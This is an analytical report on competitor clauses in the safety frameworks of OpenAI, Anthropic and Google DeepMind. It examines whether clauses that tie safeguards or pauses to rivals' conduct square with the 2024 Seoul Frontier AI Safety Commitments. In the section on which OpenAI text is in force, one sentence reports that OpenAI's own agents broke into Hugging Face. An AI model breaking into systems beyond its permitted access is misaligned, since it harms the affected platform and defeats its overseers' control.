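# Competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks and the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

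## What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their most advanced models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies signed on. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits these risks. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set in advance (the Seoul pledge).

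Companies have rewritten their frameworks since then, and some now include a competitor clause, which makes the company's safeguards, or its duty to pause, depend on what other developers do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, found one in Google DeepMind's framework. Whether such a clause is compatible with the pledge depends a good deal on the exact wording the companies agreed to in Seoul.

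### The signatories

Nine of the sixteen companies are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written safety frameworks before the summit, and the other thirteen agreed to write their own.

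Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes 01.AI, MiniMax and NVIDIA among the companies that have agreed to the commitments. The fourth must be Magic, a developer of coding models, since it is the only other company on the list from outside the original sixteen. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that further organisations were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

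Some important developers never joined the Seoul commitments, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, none of which are on METR's list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set of Chinese commitments that these four companies signed in December 2024. Seoul signatories therefore have strong rivals that have made no promises under the Seoul text.

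### The text

The document consists of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few footnotes. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary. There is no penalty for breaking them, and nobody is designated to decide whether a company has kept them.

In the preamble, the companies agree to publish their frameworks by the summit in France. They also affirm a list of current good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The update passage comes between the agreement to publish and this list. Under it, the companies may change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" for meeting the document's three outcomes,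 given "the evolving state of the science in this area". Companies that change their approach "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Critics and defenders of competitor clauses read this passage differently.

The three outcomes are headings for the eight paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V come under the first, on managing risk:

- Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of a model, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They take into account what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
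- Paragraph II is about thresholds for intolerable risk.
- In paragraph III the companies agree to explain how they will find and apply mitigations, or safeguards, that keep risks within those thresholds. The examples given are changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for model weights.
- Paragraph IV covers what a company does when a model reaches a threshold, and the Seoul pledge is its last sentence.
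- Paragraph V is a promise to keep investing in all of the above and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards.

The second outcome consists of paragraph VI, in which the companies promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs and to assign people and resources to the job. The third outcome is transparency. In paragraph VII the companies promise to report publicly on how they carry out the rest, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII they agree to explain how "if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could comply by reporting that no outsider takes part.

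### Paragraphs II and IV

Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must check whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. The company should take input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. It should explain how it arrived at the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The thresholds should also be consistent with any relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined. The text itself does not set any thresholds, either as numbers or as descriptions of dangerous abilities.

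In the copy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a footnote to the word "thresholds" in paragraph II gives companies still more choice. It lets them define thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". The same footnote also sets one requirement: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Both the open-ended phrase "other relevant risk factors" and this requirement matter to the later dispute.

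In Paragraph IV, companies commit to set out explicit processes for a model whose risks meet or exceed a threshold. Those processes must let them develop the model further, or deploy it, "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The companies make this assessment themselves. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place, so a company may go ahead with a model that has dangerous abilities if its safeguards bring the risk back below the threshold.

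The third step is the pledge, which applies "in the extreme". Companies "commit not to develop or deploy" such a model at all if "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". It covers development as well as release, so a company could not satisfy it by training a dangerous model and keeping it in-house. The pledge does not specify how long a halt would last or how a company could end one, although the logic of the paragraph suggests that better safeguards would be enough.

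The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define in a footnote as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is relative, so a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. On a literal reading, a company whose models are far behind the most advanced ones has little to do under the commitments until it catches up.

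### Capability, risk and added risk

The word "threshold" covers two quite different things, and one example can show both. Suppose a company worries that its next model could help somebody with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. A capability threshold describes what the model can do. The company might write that stronger safeguards fall due as soon as the model, in tests, gives such a person significant help towards a working weapon. A risk threshold describes how much danger is too much. The company might write that it will not accept more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that somebody uses the model in an attack that kills thousands. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

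Testers can check the capability threshold in a laboratory. To apply the risk threshold, the company also needs to know how many people would attempt such an attack, how many would get past the safeguards and how often they would succeed. Nobody has good data on that, so most companies have chosen capability thresholds. As Pistillo (2025) puts it in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, frameworks use capability levels as a proxy for risk. Above a certain level, the company presumes the risk to be intolerable unless it adds protection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with older industries, where standards for acceptable risk usually rest on explicit methods for working out how much is tolerable. METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its survey that there is no consensus in AI on what level of risk is acceptable.

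The company in the example estimates the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 100 without safeguards, which risk managers call the inherent risk. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks lower the estimate to 1 in 500, the residual risk. That is still twice the company's limit of 1 in 1,000, so by this measure the company is not allowed to go ahead.

Then a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The absolute risk of the company's model, meaning the risk it poses regardless of what other models exist, is still 1 in 500. Its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to the risk from other models, may now be close to zero, because anyone who wanted help with a weapon could get it from the rival's model. With the same model and safeguards, the company is over its limit if it counts absolute risk and under it if it counts marginal risk. The Seoul text does not use the words "absolute"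 or "marginal".

Marginal risk always needs a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers use different ones. Some are fixed to a date. METR's surveys quote a biological and chemical weapons threshold from OpenAI's framework that measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and a threshold from an earlier Anthropic framework that used online resources from 2023 as its baseline. Each new release by a competitor changes a baseline defined by what competitors currently offer, but not one fixed to a date.

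*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published the month after the summit, said that marginal risk is usually the better measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But it said it was unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own systems or only its competitors'.

### How governments and companies presented it

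The UK government summarised the pledge at the start of that day's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Leading companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had committed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Further down, the government mentioned the thresholds and said that the companies would define them. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, called it "a world first" for so many leading companies to agree to the same commitments.

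Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, particularly welcomed the companies' promise to "halt their models where they present extreme risks until they can make them safe". He evidently understood this as a promise to stop and to start again only once the models were safe. He also thought other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

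Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, said it was vital to reach international agreement on the "red lines" where AI development "would become unacceptably dangerous to public ...", and she was excited to see many parties agree to set out such lines. Her description is a little stronger than the text of the commitments, which had each company draw lines but did not require them all to draw the same ones.

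Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, presented the company's own framework as a model for others, describing the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". In the same statement, she welcomed the room for revision, saying she was "particularly glad" of the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science".

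In a safety update on the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote that under that framework it would not release a model that crossed the "Medium" risk threshold until safety measures had brought its score back to "Medium". METR's March 2025 survey quotes a higher limit for development, under which OpenAI could develop a model further only if its score after mitigation was "high" or below. Both rules, as quoted, depend on the score of OpenAI's own model.

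Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of four developers had yet to keep a promise to open their models to government testing before release. They had made the promise at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. When the magazine asked the responsible UK ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The Effective Altruism Forum post welcomed the commitments as more real than almost any alternative, but its author pointed out that they leave open where the thresholds lie and whether the safeguards suffice. Those two things determine whether a framework is any good, though the author conceded that they are hard to write into a common commitment.

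### How many frameworks appeared

The deadline was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, graded all sixteen original signatories shortly afterwards. It reported in a press release on 19 February that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment (The Midas Project, 2025). Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, breaks down the results in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

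METR's March 2025 count is consistent with these figures. It lists twelve published frameworks, two of them from the later signatories Magic and NVIDIA. The other ten came from the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. So about ten of the sixteen had published something by the deadline or within weeks of it, though xAI's document was still a draft. IBM and Samsung had issued related papers, which METR did not count as frameworks for severe risks. The summit put little pressure on companies that had not published. Its programme included no follow-up on the promised frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from RUSI, a London security think tank.

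The number has barely changed since. METR still counted twelve frameworks among twenty signatories in December 2025, the latest dated count found. Its running list names 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as companies that had agreed to the commitments but had not published a framework. The commitments are voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues report that since 1 January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

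METR's December survey found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The Seoul pledge covers both activities, but late in 2025 only six of its twenty signatories had a published framework with halting conditions for both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR's table records only whether a framework contains such conditions, not whether they would hold under pressure from a rival.

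## What the competitor clauses say and when they appeared

The first competitor clause is older than the Seoul pledge. Anthropic wrote it into its safety framework in September 2023 as an exception for emergencies, and has since rewritten it twice. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had clauses of their own by the spring of 2025. The main versions, in order of date, are these:

| Date | Framework | Role of competitors |
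|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, Beta | None in the limits, which depend on the scores of OpenAI's own models |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
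| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards to a rival's, on three conditions |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic promises to delay a model only in two competitive situations |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | The same situations, with a new definition of the models they cover |

### The rules before Seoul

Under version 1.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund quote the policy's exception in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless somebody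 stopped it. AI also had to be helpful in defending against that actor.

An ordinary rival with weaker safeguards would not have justified using the exception. Anthropic could have used it to help stop a catastrophe, but not to avoid falling behind in the market.

OpenAI (2023) published the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework three months later. It scored models from "low" to "critical", on a four-level scale, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Staff were to run the same tests on each model with and without safeguards. The limits already described, "medium" for release and "high" for further development, applied to the score with safeguards.

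For biological weapons, a model scored "high" if it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough extra help to create a known threat, and "medium" if it gave such help only to experts. If a new model scored "high" without safeguards but "medium" after OpenAI trained it to refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI could release it. If it still scored "high" after that training, OpenAI could keep working on it but not release it. If it scored "critical", OpenAI also had to stop working on it.

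The definitions of these levels do not mention competitors' models. The "low" level for weapons compares a model with existing resources, but the examples are textbooks and search engines. A rival's release would therefore not have changed the score of OpenAI's model or what OpenAI could do with it.

### The first clauses after Seoul

Anthropic broadened its exception in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, five months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. Under the new wording, in a footnote that Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. If it did, it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation that would reduce the risk to acceptable levels.

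This test is much easier to meet than the one in version 1.0, because the other developer no longer has to be a bad actor and a catastrophe no longer has to be imminent. The developer does not need to have crossed the threshold yet. The added promise to lobby for regulation does not limit how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards.

The main text was far less conditional. The summary at the start of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nothing there suggests that a competitor's behaviour could alter the commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, writes in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He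 concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

Anthropic revised the policy twice more in 2025, on 31 March and 14 May. Its changelog for those revisions describes new capability thresholds and a narrower security standard, but does not mention any change to the footnote.

Google DeepMind's clause is in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. The company presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they benefit society much less if only some developers apply them. Its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, in much more detail.

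### Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced the Beta on 15 April 2025. It drops the "low" and "medium" levels and keeps two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

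The competitor clause is section 4.3, headed "Marginal risk". It concerns a rival that develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if:

- it assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
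- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI writes "adjust", not "lower". But the third condition would be pointless if the only adjustments were upwards.

The trigger is tighter than the one in Anthropic's footnote in two respects. The rival must already have acted, whereas Anthropic could respond to a developer that was only on track to cross a threshold. The adjustment is also limited to one area, so a rival's poorly protected hacking model would not justify weaker safeguards against biological weapons. But the rival only has to develop the system, not release it. It would be hard to confirm rigorously what safeguards a competitor applies to a model it has not released, so a public release is the likelier trigger.

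The third condition is weaker than it looks because it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the rival's level. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with very few. The main constraint would then be the first condition, which is OpenAI's own assessment of overall risk in a world where the rival's system already exists.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2, describes the trigger as a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, leaving out systems that a rival has only developed. It also says OpenAI will keep safeguards "at a level more protective" but doesn't say that the comparison is with the rival. Someone who read only the post might expect a narrower clause with a firmer minimum than the framework contains.

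Section 4.3 does not specify who decides, so OpenAI's ordinary procedure presumably applies. Under that procedure, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes recommendations on safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. No outsider has to agree that the rival's safeguards are worse, though outsiders could object once OpenAI makes the public acknowledgement.

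The clause's effect on a halt is less clear. In all three areas that OpenAI tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), its response to a Critical model is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Section 4.3 covers rivals' Critical systems as well as their High ones, and lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards that we require". The text allows OpenAI to read this as permission to set a lower Critical standard, and so end a halt sooner, or to read the halt as a separate rule that the clause does not affect.

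### What changed from the Beta

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI previously would not release a model presenting more than a "medium risk", but that a "critical risk" model might now be acceptable if a rival had already released a similar one. Both claims have a basis in the texts, but the comparison treats two changes as one.

The old limit applied to a model's score with its safeguards on, while the new thresholds describe what a model can do before safeguards. OpenAI tests for them using versions of the model that almost never refuse requests. Under version 2, OpenAI can release a High model regardless of what its rivals do, provided it judges the safeguards sufficient. The Beta also allowed it to release a model that scored "high" without safeguards if the safeguards brought the score down to "medium". Rivals' conduct matters only to the second change, in section 4.3, which concerns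 how strong the safeguards have to be.

Version 2 also uses its fixed 2021 baseline to decide which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning people could not cause the same outcome using existing tools without frontier AI. A competitor's new model therefore cannot take a danger off the list. OpenAI notes that Meta's framework helped inform these criteria.

### Competitors in ordinary safety decisions

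Section 4.2 of the framework, which covers routine decisions about whether safeguards are good enough, also mentions competitors. The Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability, the associated risks and the safeguards in place, and then "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate this baseline, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

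OpenAI does not explain whether a high baseline calls for more caution or less. In section 4.3, it reasons that a rival's unprotected system limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve, which suggests that a high baseline would make weaker safeguards easier to accept. A high baseline could also be a reason for extra caution, since the world is already in more danger.

If so, section 4.2 lets OpenAI take rivals into account without meeting the conditions in section 4.3. OpenAI would only have to find that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, given what was already available. It would not have to confirm anything rigorously, announce an adjustment or stay ahead of the rival. Its general promise to publish its reasons for going ahead with major deployments would still apply, though it may redact or summarise them. Those reasons would show that a competitor's model had influenced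 the decision only if OpenAI chose to include the point.

Only deployed models count toward the baseline in section 4.2. A system that a rival keeps in-house should not affect that baseline but could trigger section 4.3.

### Which OpenAI text is in force

Version 2 still appears to be in force, although OpenAI has announced a replacement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. In the breach, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was doing the rewrite because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in the document, much of which dates from 2023.

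Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the existing text. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework. No new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. OpenAI has published nothing that indicates whether the rewrite will keep section 4.3.

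OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The passages on accepting and mitigating risk contain no competitor clause, but competitors' models can still inform the risk assessments, because OpenAI lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among its sources. The company says that the two documents together set out its practices, and that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. A decision to lower safeguards under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework would therefore still have to meet the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s rule on residual risk.

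### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic rewrote its policy from scratch in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. The earlier policy had committed the company to bring the absolute risk of its models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to those recommendations.

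The two appear side by side for four capability thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The gap is clearest for novel weapons. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones, called ASL-3, to a wider range of uses. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls and measures against the theft of model weights. The company also plans to study the most worrying routes to such weapons and share recommendations with policymakers.

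The recommendation for the industry is that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make such attacks significantly more likely. Anthropic expects this to require safeguards that even a well-funded team could not reliably get around. It would probably also require security close to RAND SL4, a standard that Williams and Freund explain would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic had previously presented this kind of security as something it would implement itself.

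Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously for known types of weapons and for sabotage, though it will not guarantee this. It makes no such forecast for novel weapons. At the threshold for automated research, it expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of such advanced AI.

Even the industry recommendations depend partly on competitors. At the automated-research threshold, security should be strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers bound by such a regime would not have to guard against theft by each other.

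### The three scenarios

Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, this meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
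- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and will delay its own models until it does.
- **General upleveling.** There is strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. This applies to all its models.

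The Appendix leaves out the case of a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so a single careless one rules it out. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, though it would still have to carry out its company plans and might have to copy an easy improvement from somebody else.

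A model can also be dangerous without being highly capable as Anthropic defines it. If a model crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons before it could greatly speed up AI research, neither duty to delay would apply, even if Anthropic were far ahead of everyone else. The company would instead follow its own plan for that threshold.

Anthropic decides which scenario it is in, but warns that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, handles questions of interpretation.

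### Extra approval when marginal risk matters

Outside the scenarios, Anthropic can justify going ahead by comparing its models with those of other companies. The policy calls this "marginal risk analysis". The analysis belongs in the Risk Reports that the company promises to publish every three to six months.

Anthropic must make extra disclosures if it finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. A separate provision requires Anthropic to acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

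The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also explicitly approve the report. A comparison with rivals that played only a minor part would have to be disclosed but would not need this extra approval. Williams and Freund describe the extra approval as required whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, which is broader than the policy's requirement.

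This is the closest thing in version 3 to OpenAI's section 4.3, but the conditions are quite different. Anthropic has to write down its case, and if the comparison matters enough, people outside day-to-day management have to accept it. OpenAI's leadership can decide alone, subject to oversight by a board committee. Anthropic does not have to show that its decision leaves overall risk unchanged, or that it is safer than the rival.

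### Changes up to July 2026

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. The latest version found is 3.4, effective 8 July. That version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains all three scenarios, and the rule on extra approval is unchanged.

Version 3.1, of 2 April, added a passage on cases that the scenarios do not cover. In it, Anthropic states that its commitments do not prevent it from holding back a model in such cases, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The passage applies directly to the close race with a careless rival, but it commits Anthropic only to considering a pause. Anthropic described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications.

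Under version 3.2, of 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust can therefore have outside reviewers check a marginal-risk comparison with competitors before it decides whether to accept it. Version 3.3, of 26 May, redefined the threshold for novel weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. One footnote suggests measuring this against a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

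The new definition of a highly capable model, which Anthropic revised in versions 3.1 and 3.4, affects the competitor clause more than any other change. A model now qualifies if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend points to further acceleration.

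Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's illustration, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9).

In version 3.4, Anthropic also said it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed constant. In that case, it would have no duty under the first two scenarios to delay its models, however large its lead or careful its rivals, unless the models could also replace its research staff.

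### Starting high or starting low

Williams and Freund identify the main change in Anthropic's approach. Under the old policy, the company started from a high level of safeguards and could come down if competitors did not match it. Under version 3, it starts from a lower level and goes up if they do, or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's section 4.3 works like Anthropic's old policy. The difference comes out when both companies' rules are applied to a model that meets OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's definition of highly capable:

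| Situation | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Full safeguards | A strong argument that risk is contained, with delay if needed |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Full safeguards | Match or exceed the rivals, with delay if needed |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | May lower safeguards, on three conditions | Company plans apply, with no duty to delay |
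| The company cannot tell what rivals are doing | Full safeguards | Best judgement, with no duty to delay unless the evidence is clear or strong |

The results could be much the same in the first two rows. The starting point matters most in the last row. OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation before it may lower its safeguards, so its stricter rule stays in place if it knows too little about a rival. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence before it has to delay, so the same lack of information leaves its looser rule in place. Companies rarely publish enough about their unreleased models or their security for a competitor to be sure, and Anthropic expects to lack information in many cases. OpenAI's advantage here depends on how it uses section 4.2, which could already have let a less rigorous view of rivals' deployments influence what counts as full safeguards.

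The comparison is less one-sided when the rival is careless. OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so it falls if they are poor. Anthropic's minimum is its own list of company plans, including the promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and a competitor's behaviour does not lower it.

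## The case that the clauses break the pledge and the case that they fit its wording

Anthropic's version 3 is the hardest of the competitor clauses to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, and OpenAI's section 4.3 is the easiest. The signatories did not mention competitors in the commitments, so critics and defenders of the clauses both have to argue from phrases about other matters.

### What the companies have written about Seoul

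OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, does not discuss rivals, although it is the obvious place to look for a defence. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling" the promises it had made at Bletchley and Seoul, and restated the limits of the Beta framework, which was then still in force.

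OpenAI announced that it would release a revised framework later in the year, with "refinements to our risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more". The competitor clause, Section 4.3, appeared two months later in a framework that does not mention Seoul. OpenAI's assurance therefore covers the old limits but not the competitor clause.

Anthropic came closer to addressing the question. It wrote in the introduction to version 2.0 of its policy that the policy "also helps satisfy" the Seoul commitments. The same document contains the competitor footnote, so the company apparently saw no conflict, but it did not explain why. The sentence is about the policy as a whole, and "helps satisfy" is a modest claim. In a post published the same day, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate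 safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic refers to California's AI safety law but does not mention Seoul.

None of these documents explains how a competitor clause fits paragraph IV, so the defence below is reconstructed from the Seoul text. Either company might defend its clause on other grounds.

### The case for a breach

Under the pledge, as AGORA reproduces it, a company must not develop or deploy a model if "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". That is the only condition, and it does not depend on what other developers do.

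The signatories could have written an exception into paragraph IV, as they did elsewhere. In paragraph VII they promise transparency "except insofar as" it would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets, and they soften paragraphs I, II and VII with "as appropriate". Paragraph IV contains no such phrase. It is also the only one of the eight paragraphs in which the companies use "commit" as a verb. In its press release, the UK government described a promise for "the most extreme circumstances" but did not add an exception for competitors.

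A defender can answer that paragraph IV does not need an exception if the thresholds already contain one. If a company defines intolerable risk partly by what rivals have released, a careless rival's release may keep the company from ever reaching the threshold at which the pledge applies. The lack of an exception in paragraph IV is then only weak evidence that the clauses break the pledge, and the dispute becomes one about what a threshold may include.

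Critics can also argue that the paragraph concerns only the risk from a company's own model, since it applies when that "model or system poses risks" at or above a threshold. A rival's release makes the world more dangerous, but it does not change how much the company's own model could help an attacker. Defenders would reply that the risk a model poses depends on its surroundings. In paragraph I, the companies agree to consider "the context in which they are developed and deployed", and if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, the company's model arguably poses little risk in that context. This is a possible reading, though "context" more naturally refers to who uses the company's model and for what.

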